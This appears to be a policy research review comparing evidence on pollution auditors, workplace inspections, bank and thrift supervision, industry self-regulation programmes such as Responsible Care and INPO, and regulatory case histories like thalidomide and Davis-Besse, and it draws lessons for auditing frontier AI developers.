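Auditors' reports under the old system were largely false. For airborne particles, a major health hazard, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, but the re-checkers found only 19 per cent in that range. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the re-checkers found 59 per cent.

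Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. The approximate shares below are derived from the study's estimates.

| | Readings over the limit, according to auditors | Readings over the limit, according to re-checks | Violations that auditors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
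| Old system | 15.5% | 44.3% | 35% |
| New system | 33.1% | 38.5% | 86% |

The last column corresponds to the chance that a hazard ends up in a truthful report, which is a × d × r in the model of when a firm takes a precaution. Few reforms improve a probability like this so much in two years.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new rules still put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, while the re-checkers found 14 per cent there.

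About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. However, they think the extreme readings were real because those plants had long records of violations.

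The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Compliance barely improved because the regulator rarely took strong action against small violations. It ordered a power cut or threatened closure in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by up to half, but in over 70 per cent when pollution was more than ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters, and those were the plants that cut their pollution.

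The experiment made four changes at once, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The results fit the theory of auditor conflict, which predicts that auditors tell the truth once their clients stop paying them, but they can't show that this change alone was enough. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep shopping for lenient ones. If the fee went up but nobody checked the work, an auditor could keep the extra money, or share it with the plant, and go on inventing readings.

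Two findings hint at which parts mattered, and both concern checking the auditors' work. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but this is a comparison over time rather than a randomised one. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after a re-check at one of their plants, though the researchers call this evidence tentative. The study has no separate evidence on the effect of changing who pays the auditors.

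The new system was probably worth its cost. The researchers estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if re-checkers and auditors began to collude.

### Safety inspections at work

Governments can also send their own inspectors, and workplace safety agencies sometimes randomly select which workplaces to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in California that had received random inspections with 409 similar ones that had not. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces' injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent and their injury costs by 26 per cent. The researchers found no evidence that inspected firms lost jobs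 or sales, or were more likely to close.

These estimates have wide margins of error. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18 per cent for the fall in injuries and from about 8 to 51 per cent for the fall in costs.

The comparison also had a weakness. The inspections were random, but the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn the names, so they couldn't compare the chosen firms with the unchosen ones. Instead, they used similar firms in the same industry and region. CLEAR's review for the US Department of Labor, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the causal evidence "moderate" for this reason. The reviewers noted that inspectors had some freedom to skip selected firms, and that skipped firms might have ended up in the comparison group.

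The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal programme, with data on both the workplaces chosen by lottery and those not chosen. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, held the lottery among the most dangerous workplaces outside construction, generally those with injury rates two to four times the national average. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, it covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, mostly factories, transport and warehousing businesses, and nursing homes.

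Being chosen for inspection led to 3 per cent fewer injuries that kept people off work, averaged over the year of the inspection and the next three. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. The usual cut-off is 5 per cent. Arnold Ventures calls the finding "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

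The federal study is a good reason to lower expectations based on California, because it is stronger and found a third of the effect. It covered about 16 times as many workplaces and used a true lottery, and the researchers had publicly registered their plan of analysis.

Still, the two studies do not directly contradict each other. The federal estimate of 3 per cent covers every workplace the lottery chose, including the one in five or so that OSHA never visited. For those it did visit, the reduction was 4 per cent, within California's margin of error. OSHA also inspected 24 per cent of the workplaces that lost the lottery during the next three years, which probably made the effect of inspections look smaller. California's figures came from all workers' compensation claims, while the federal ones came only from injuries with days away from work.

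Even a small effect can be worth paying for. Each federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 injuries. If that effect is real, the agency spent about $4,250 per injury prevented.

Both studies measure what a visit adds in a country that already has inspectors. A workplace that was not picked in the lottery knew that an inspector could arrive the following year, so it had reason to be careful too. Abolishing the inspectorate could therefore do much more harm than a 3 per cent effect suggests.

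### Letting inspectors choose

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in Gujarat, run alongside the one on auditors, that doubled the rate of government inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The plants became only slightly more compliant.

The researchers think the extra inspections went to the wrong places. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), in the working-paper version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, estimated that the random inspections cost plants only about half as much as the regulator's.

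The researchers measured the value of the regulator's judgement by building a mathematical model of how it chose which plants to inspect and fitting the model to the experiment. In their simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution by three times as much as the same number of random ones. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, because nobody observed the two policies side by side. The regulator targeted well despite having poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

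The two Gujarat experiments compare auditors and inspectors about as directly as any, since they ran in the same state at the same time. The audit reform reduced average pollution, while doubling inspections made little difference. The comparison is unfair to inspectors, though, because random visits are a poor version of what they normally do. The audit reform also did little to bring plants within the legal limit. And the auditors could not punish anyone, so any effect they had depended on the regulator reading and acting on their reports.

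### Three accidents of financial regulation

In the 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan associations went through something like an experiment in removing inspectors, which would be hard to justify doing deliberately. These institutions, also called thrifts, took deposits and mostly lent money for homes. In September 1983 the regional body that supervised them in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. Staff got short notice and poor relocation packages, and 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned, leaving only two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts.

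Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that splits similar firms into groups almost at random. The move was unrelated to the thrifts' condition, and the rules stayed the same. The researchers therefore compared the roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts in the region with those elsewhere that kept their supervisors.

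The thrifts with little supervision made more risky property loans. By the end of 1985, the share of their assets in such loans had risen by over 7 percentage points relative to other thrifts. They also grew between 15 and 21 per cent faster on average. Their official capital ratios, which measure the capital available to absorb losses, improved slightly. But the improvement came from accounting devices, and the solid part of their capital shrank by about 1 per cent of assets. An official who read only the thrifts' reports would have thought they were becoming safer.

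In early 1986, other regions lent about 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive inspection. They and the local staff issued many enforcement actions and sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the visiting supervisors and examiners arrived.

The researchers attribute roughly 24 additional failures and $5.4 billion in losses for the government's insurance fund to the lack of supervision. They call this calculation naive because it assumes that the link between risky lending and failure was the same in this region as in others. The broader finding that weaker oversight made failures more likely and more expensive is better supported, and it also appears in the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021).

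The Texas oil boom and the crash that followed probably don't explain the extra risk-taking. The results hardly changed when the researchers left Texas out, and thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, took more risks than those in neighbouring Missouri, which kept its supervisors. Commercial banks in the affected region had a different supervisor and did not take more risks.

The thrift study shows what happens when supervisors leave, but it provides little evidence about how supervisors with different employers behave. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks with state charters, every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank cannot pick the more lenient examiner when it is in trouble. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank under the same rules in examinations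 from 1996 to 2010.

Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed those downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the ratings of management quality, which probably depend most on the examiner's judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners.

The researchers argue that federal examiners were not excessively tough, because states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures and their banks were less likely to repay government rescue money after the 2008 financial crisis. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because states differ in many other ways. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) says more cautiously that inconsistency "may adversely impact" regulation.

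Agarwal and colleagues also found that the most important cause of leniency was concern for the local economy. State examiners became more lenient relative to federal ones when local conditions were bad, which is when banks most need scrutiny. Some state agencies also lacked money and skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the "revolving door" theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of working for them later.

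Until the mid-1990s, both sets of examiners oversaw these banks at the same time. Oversight became more lenient after they began alternating. The new schedule saved the banks some paperwork, but it left them without strict examiners half the time.

Investment advisers went through a more lasting change of supervisor when the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved medium-sized advisers from the Securities and Exchange Commission to state regulators. Larger advisers stayed with the commission. Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar found in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (2019) that client complaints rose against the advisers who moved, relative to those who stayed. The increase was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources. A complaint doesn't prove misconduct, but the pattern fits what happened with the thrifts and the banks.

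### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors were private, but they worked for a regulator that could shut down a factory. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had utilities cut off at about 10 per cent of the plants. The White House Accord gives AI auditors no such backing, so even if they became as honest as Gujarat's did, companies might change their behaviour less.

The proposals to pay AI auditors from a levy or a common pool include only one of the four changes made in Gujarat. On this evidence, a legislature that adopts such a pool should also stop companies from choosing their auditors and have someone re-check the auditors' work.

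Re-checking is harder in AI because the standards are unsettled. A pollution auditor measures the concentration of a known substance against a legal limit, and a second person with the same equipment can repeat the reading. A second team could also repeat an AI auditor's tests on the same model, which would expose invented results. But if both teams used a test that missed a dangerous ability, their results would agree but be wrong. A bonus for accuracy could then reward auditors for missing the same dangers as the re-checkers.

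The Gujarat reform succeeded because the auditors mostly knew how to do the job but had reasons not to. AI auditors may be honest and still not know what to look for. The same reform would help them much less, since it mainly made auditors more honest.

The small number of AI companies is another difficulty. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 34 to 42 audit firms in a given year, so the researchers could assign auditors by lottery and change them each year. Only six companies signed the Accord, and few auditors understand frontier models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in markets where getting to know a client is expensive. This would suit AI, because learning how one developer trains and tests its models takes time. But a longer assignment also gives the auditor more time to grow close to the client, so the re-checks would matter more.

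With only six companies, even a well-designed experiment could not prove much. If a lottery gave three of them a stricter auditor, the clearest possible outcome would be for those three to have the three best safety records. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so chance alone would produce that result 5 per cent of the time, which only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance. The federal inspection lottery covered 13,251 workplaces and the harm it tracked was common, but its result still fell short of that standard.

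We therefore can't use these studies to estimate how much any overseer would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. They are more useful for understanding how firms and overseers behave, which depends less on the type of harm. Like AI developers, the thrifts were taking on unfamiliar work. Congress had recently allowed them into new kinds of lending, and they expanded this lending fastest where they had little supervision. A government that passes an AI law but doesn't hire the staff to enforce it should expect something similar. But thrift owners could also gamble with deposits that the government insured. AI companies have no such insurance, although they wouldn't bear all the losses from a catastrophe either.

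Other regions could help the thrift supervisors because those regions had trained staff who knew the same rules. No government has a similar reserve of AI specialists, so an AI agency that lost most of its staff to industry would probably take longer than the thrift supervisors' two years to recover.

A national AI agency could face the same economic pressure as the state bank examiners if its government relied on AI companies for growth or for an advantage over rival countries. In the United States, a federal agency might be better staffed than a state one, but the banking study does not show that it would be tougher on an industry that matters to the national economy.

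An AI agency with few testers would need to choose its targets carefully, as Gujarat's inspectors did. Their judgement was valuable because they could visit the plants they suspected. Under the voluntary executive order of June 2026, American agencies cannot inspect AI developers on suspicion.

In their Gujarat research, Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman, who proposed testing inspectors by secretly changing something and checking whether they report the change. This idea might get around the shortage of AI companies to study. A public body could have specialists plant known faults in copies of a model and count how many an auditor finds and reports, so the results would come from many faults rather than from six companies. A company's safety team, an outside evaluator and a government institute could all test the same copies, which would allow the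 direct comparison that no study has yet made. This would measure only competence and honesty under test conditions, and planted faults might be easier to find than natural ones. The public body would still need other evidence on whether anyone fixed the faults that the testers reported.

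## Statistical comparisons of self-regulation and outside checks

Several industries have policed themselves for decades, and researchers have compared the companies that joined these programmes with those that didn't. These comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments because companies usually choose whether to join. But they cover thousands of plants over many years and involve voluntary promises much like those in the White House Accord. The best-studied programme is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry started in 1989.

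### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so careless companies damaged the reputation of careful ones. The industry's main trade association therefore made all its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

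The practices told companies what to do but not how much to achieve. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and nobody outside had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

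To see whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and industry would normally release each year. They then scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate, and compared how quickly the scores of members and non-members improved.

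Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 standard deviations a year in the comparison of firms and 0.021 in the comparison of plants. Members were also dirtier than their peers when the programme began, perhaps because companies with bad records had the most to gain from appearing respectable.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years. After 1990 the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies that stayed out. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of its benefit.

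King and Lenox tried to account for hidden differences between members and non-members by comparing each firm with itself over time. This removes any difference that stays the same from year to year, but the effect of membership can then be estimated only from firms that joined or left during the period. There were few of these, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme slowed its members down, though they are more confident that it did not speed them up.

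Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that even this is hard to conclude from so few firms, and that some data on plants' output were unreliable. A plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also suspect that the firms that joined often found pollution hardest to reduce, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

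They looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join, since it would have to do some of the work anyway. That pressure would not directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. If pollution at the Louisiana plant changed when pressure elsewhere led Dow to join, the programme was probably responsible. The method fails if Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant too.

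An early draft found that the programme raised members' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and plant size, by 7 to 9 per cent in several versions of the analysis. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, or 15.1 per cent after adjusting for size. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress.

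The exact figure deserves little weight. The draft also reports that, with the same adjustments, members' air pollution fell by 11.8 per cent a year in the 1990s, against 2.6 per cent for non-members. The finding that the programme did harm therefore depends heavily on the statistical corrections. But two pairs of researchers using different methods found no average reduction in pollution due to the programme.

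### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

The programme has a better record on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that it prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. The study counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. A simpler comparison of members with similar non-members gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

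The smaller estimate is easier to believe. The pair's presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, shows that member plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The model arrives at a 69 per cent reduction only by assuming that members would otherwise have had 4.31, nearly four times the rate at other plants. It also predicts 6.70 accidents per 100 plants from the causes that Responsible Care addresses, which cannot be right because those accidents are only part of the 4.31. The main result is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

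Even so, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An accident costs the company money through damage, legal claims and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention to safety. Workers also have a strong reason to cooperate. Pollution mostly harms people outside the company. Many of the chemicals were unregulated, and reducing emissions often required expensive new equipment. Responsible Care made chief executives sign a yearly report and answer to their peers at regional meetings. That may have been enough to make them take precautions that were already in their interest, but not ones that mainly benefited others.

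The programme may have protected the industry's reputation more than its neighbours. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. This is worrying if investors and the public were trusting a promise nobody had checked. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because shared membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

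### Adding outside certification

The industry responded to such criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's 2002 article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, a vice president of Responsible Care said the programme had "significantly changed", with a new management system and some third-party checks. From 2005 every member had to be certified by an outside auditor.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the new system in an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company has to renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but certification sets no limit on how much it can pollute.

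Certification had no detectable effect on pollution. In the final version of the study (2019), the researchers followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change in non-members'. They also corrected for companies choosing whether to join. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar method on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

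Certification may still have had an effect too small or uneven to detect, especially on accidents, which are rare. But if it had had a large effect on the programme, at least one of these studies should have detected it. The most likely reason for the disappointing results is that the auditors were certifying procedures, and a company can have an excellent procedure for setting goals and still set easy ones. The White House Accord gives its external auditors a similarly narrow job, since they check only whether a company's controls work as intended.

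### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. People who favour self-regulation often cite it as a success. Like Responsible Care, it belongs to the industry it oversees, but it sends teams to inspect its members, whereas the chemical companies at first only assessed themselves.

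The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has about 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry, according to an interview with one of its executives, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). The utilities fund INPO, and their chief executives make up its board. Place says the board expects INPO to be demanding, and the process does put pressure on the utilities, even though INPO should be a weak overseer by the usual test of independence.

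INPO wrote its own section of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which explains how the reviews work:

1. A team visits each plant about every two years. Major reviews, which INPO carries out to the standards of a world association of nuclear operators, have usually involved 18 to 25 experts. Smaller visits take place in between.
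2. The reviewers watch operating crews deal with simulated emergencies, and examine maintenance, training, fire protection and the attitudes of managers.
3. The visit ends with a meeting at which the utility's chief executive hears the results. On the smaller visits, these include a score from 1 to 5 for the plant's overall performance. The reviewers may also pass on suspicions that they can't yet prove, so that the company can act before anything goes wrong.
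4. Between visits, INPO staff study data from every plant for early signs of decline. A plant that is getting worse receives more attention and may have to follow a recovery plan.

The chief executives meet several times a year, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that they have to attend a meeting where they discuss the plants' evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. The discussions are private, which probably makes them franker, but the public can't see which plants are doing badly.

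The companies also have a financial reason to watch each other. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, an accident at one reactor can leave the owners of all the others with part of the bill. Devanney, a blogger critical of the federal regulator, says this makes the plants "the effective insurers of each other". He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance. But utilities already shared this liability before the Three Mile Island accident and founded INPO only afterwards, so the liability was not enough by itself to make them set up such a system.

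INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. They call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase from Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO. A manager who ignores INPO knows that it may share its findings with the NRC.

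### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors perform much better than they did in 1979. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. This measures reliability rather than safety, but plants that rarely break down also put fewer demands on their safety systems. INPO's section of the national report adds that unplanned shutdowns have become much less frequent in the past decade, safety systems work more reliably, and far fewer plants receive low ratings. Place says that since 2020 the industry has beaten its yearly targets for reducing events that can lead to serious accidents.

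These are mostly the industry's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Place himself gives the utilities most of the credit. Every American nuclear operator joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead.

Government rules also changed after Three Mile Island, and from the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold almost half the country's reactors to companies that had to compete for customers. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), associate these changes with a rise of about 10 per cent in reactors' operating performance, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear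 Safety* (2014) that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and that some measures improved. INPO oversaw both the plants that were sold and those that weren't, so it can't explain the difference between them.

INPO probably helped. It gave plants a way to learn from each other's mistakes and chief executives a reason to care about problems they might otherwise never have heard of. But nobody has measured how much it helped or shown that it would have worked without the NRC. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that the commission wanted stronger self-policing, but only as "an important supplement to government oversight".

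### Auditors for hire

The Accord relies on auditors the companies choose, so studies of other private auditors are relevant. Many clothing and electronics brands hire firms to inspect their suppliers' factories for unsafe conditions, unpaid overtime and child labour. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016).

"Monitoring Global Supply Chains" (2016) found that auditors reported fewer violations if the factory was paying for the audit. They also reported fewer if they had inspected the same factory before, if the team had less training or experience, or if all its members were men. Some of these factors affect what auditors are willing to report, and others affect what they are able to notice. A reform that only changes who pays would not help auditors notice more violations.

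The study measured reported violations, and nobody rechecked the factories to see which teams were right. The Gujarat researchers did make that check on pollution auditors. Factories that pay for their own audits may also differ from other factories. Still, the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment. The result on repeat visits presents a difficulty for AI audits, because auditors need long assignments to get to know a developer. Changing some members of the team at each audit would keep most of the knowledge while bringing in people with no ties to the client.

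Companies pay their own financial auditors, but a public body also checks those auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Some of those firms are abroad, and several foreign governments refused to let the inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux used these refusals in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) to compare foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't.

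Auditors who were open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, and none of these measures proves that an audit was correct. But the prospect of inspection seems to have made auditors stricter even though their clients still paid them. The Gujarat experiment left open whether checks could do this without a change in pay, because it changed auditors' pay and checked their work at the same time.

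### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

King and Lenox hypothesise that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. Two industries are too few to test this. The table compares the two programmes with the Accord.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | Industry staff and experts from other plants | Internal staff and an auditor the company hires |
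| Penalty for a poor result | Expulsion, never used | Pressure from other chief executives, possible referral to the regulator | None stated |
| Regulator backing the programme | No | Yes | No |
| Members share the cost of an accident | Only through reputation | Yes, by law | Only through reputation |

The Accord is closer to Responsible Care in most respects. Both require an outside auditor, but Responsible Care's requirement, added in 2005, had no measurable effect on chemical plants. The government can act against an AI company, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026, but the NRC's power over a reactor is permanent and tied to published rules, so a utility knows what will prompt action against it.

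The difference in liability is just as important. If one utility's reactor melts down, the others may have to pay, so each has a financial reason to report a careless operator. An AI company shares the embarrassment when a competitor's model causes harm, but it may also win the competitor's customers. Congress could give AI companies a similar incentive to utilities' by making all frontier developers contribute to a fund for damage that any of their models causes. The companies would then lose money by keeping quiet about each other's failings. Setting the contributions would be difficult, because nobody has the accident records that insurers normally use.

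AI developers have one advantage over the chemical industry because there are few of them. Six chief executives can meet in one room, and no company can go unnoticed. But the utilities that founded INPO were not competing for customers as AI companies are, so they had little to lose by showing each other their problems. INPO is now finding it harder to get this openness from companies developing new kinds of reactor. Place says that these companies want to protect their designs, and that INPO is drafting confidentiality agreements just to be able to talk to some of them. Frontier AI developers are more like these companies than like the old utilities.

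The chemical industry studies suggest which AI risks companies would handle well on their own. A developer loses money if someone steals its model or if the model deletes a customer's files, so pressure from other companies may be enough to make it take precautions. It bears much less of the harm if criminals use the model against strangers. Responsible Care's record on pollution is a better guide to risks of that kind, and outside penalties matter more for them.

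The law made every large plant, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care, report its toxic releases in the same form. Without those reports, researchers couldn't have shown that the program had failed to reduce pollution. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies don't yet publish their incidents and near misses in a common format. Unless a law makes them do so, the Accord could fail in the same way and no one would be able to prove it.

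## Case histories from medicine, nuclear power, aviation and biotechnology

Official inquiries can show how an overseer came to miss a hazard, because investigators can read the memos and question the people involved. Statistics rarely show this, though they can show that one kind of oversight tends to work better than another. Five well-documented cases come from drug regulation, nuclear power, aviation and genetic engineering. In four of them, a government agency had the legal power to stop the work, but the agency used that power well in only one.

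### Thalidomide

Thalidomide, a sleeping pill launched in 1957 by the German company Grünenthal, caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 children worldwide, most visibly missing or shortened limbs. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, an employee had taken samples home to his pregnant wife the year before the launch, and their daughter was born without ears. Doctors took almost five years to connect such defects with the drug.

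In September 1960 the American company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill, in the United States, where manufacturers had to show that a drug was safe before marketing it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined a month earlier. She recalled in an FDA oral history that her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy job for a newcomer. The agency had only twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewing new drugs, some of them part-time.

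If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, approval was automatic. But Kelsey and her two fellow reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in the application. The chemist, who read German, noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. Kelsey thought most of the doctors' reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies. The agency declared the application incomplete, Merrell sent more material, and the reviewers found that incomplete too.

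In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell to explain, and also asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, since a drug that damaged an adult's nerves within months might harm a fetus exposed to it for longer. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and offered a warning label instead of a new study.

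Merrell kept telephoning her and said it wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, its best season for sedatives. She still hadn't approved it on 30 November 1961, when Merrell told her that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug in Germany. Even then, as Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* points out, Merrell left its application open. The company withdrew the application the following March.

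Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. She described her objections as largely theoretical and said the news from Germany surprised her. But the law put the burden of proof on the company, so she only had to recognise that its evidence was poor. John Swann, an FDA historian, told The World (2013) that the law "did work in this case."

That is encouraging for AI, because evaluators can tell when a developer's evidence is weak, even though they often can't tell whether a model is dangerous. An agency can act on that weakness only if the developer has to prove its case, which the executive order of June 2026 doesn't require.

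The FDA did much worse at getting information from the company. Merrell had named thirty or forty doctors who were testing thalidomide. When the agency asked for a complete list in April 1962, it received more than 1,000 names. Merrell had told many of these doctors that approval was near and that they needn't bother much with records. FDA staff eventually linked about ten deformed births to pills supplied for the trials and at least seven more to pills obtained abroad.

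The FDA had controlled the sale of new drugs but not the trials that came first. Congress changed the law within months, and companies then had to send the agency their safety evidence before testing a drug on people. AI law has a similar gap when it covers a model's release but not the developer's internal use of it.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers were repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, when the nozzle tipped sideways. Leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin steel lining, which was never designed for the purpose, held back the pressurised water. A summary of the case, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, calls it a near miss and says the workers found the cavity by chance.

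The corrosion had continued for at least four years. Throughout that time the federal regulator, the NRC, had resident inspectors, government employees who work at the plant full-time. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit agency of Congress, lists the signs that were available to them:

- The rate of unexplained leaks had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. The legal limit was 1 gallon, so nobody pursued it.
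- Staff had to clean boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. They had seldom needed to before.
- Acid and rust kept clogging the filters of the radiation monitors. NRC inspection reports called this a "distraction to plant personnel".
- A company official said he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000. The inspector didn't remember them, and said he wouldn't have thought them significant.

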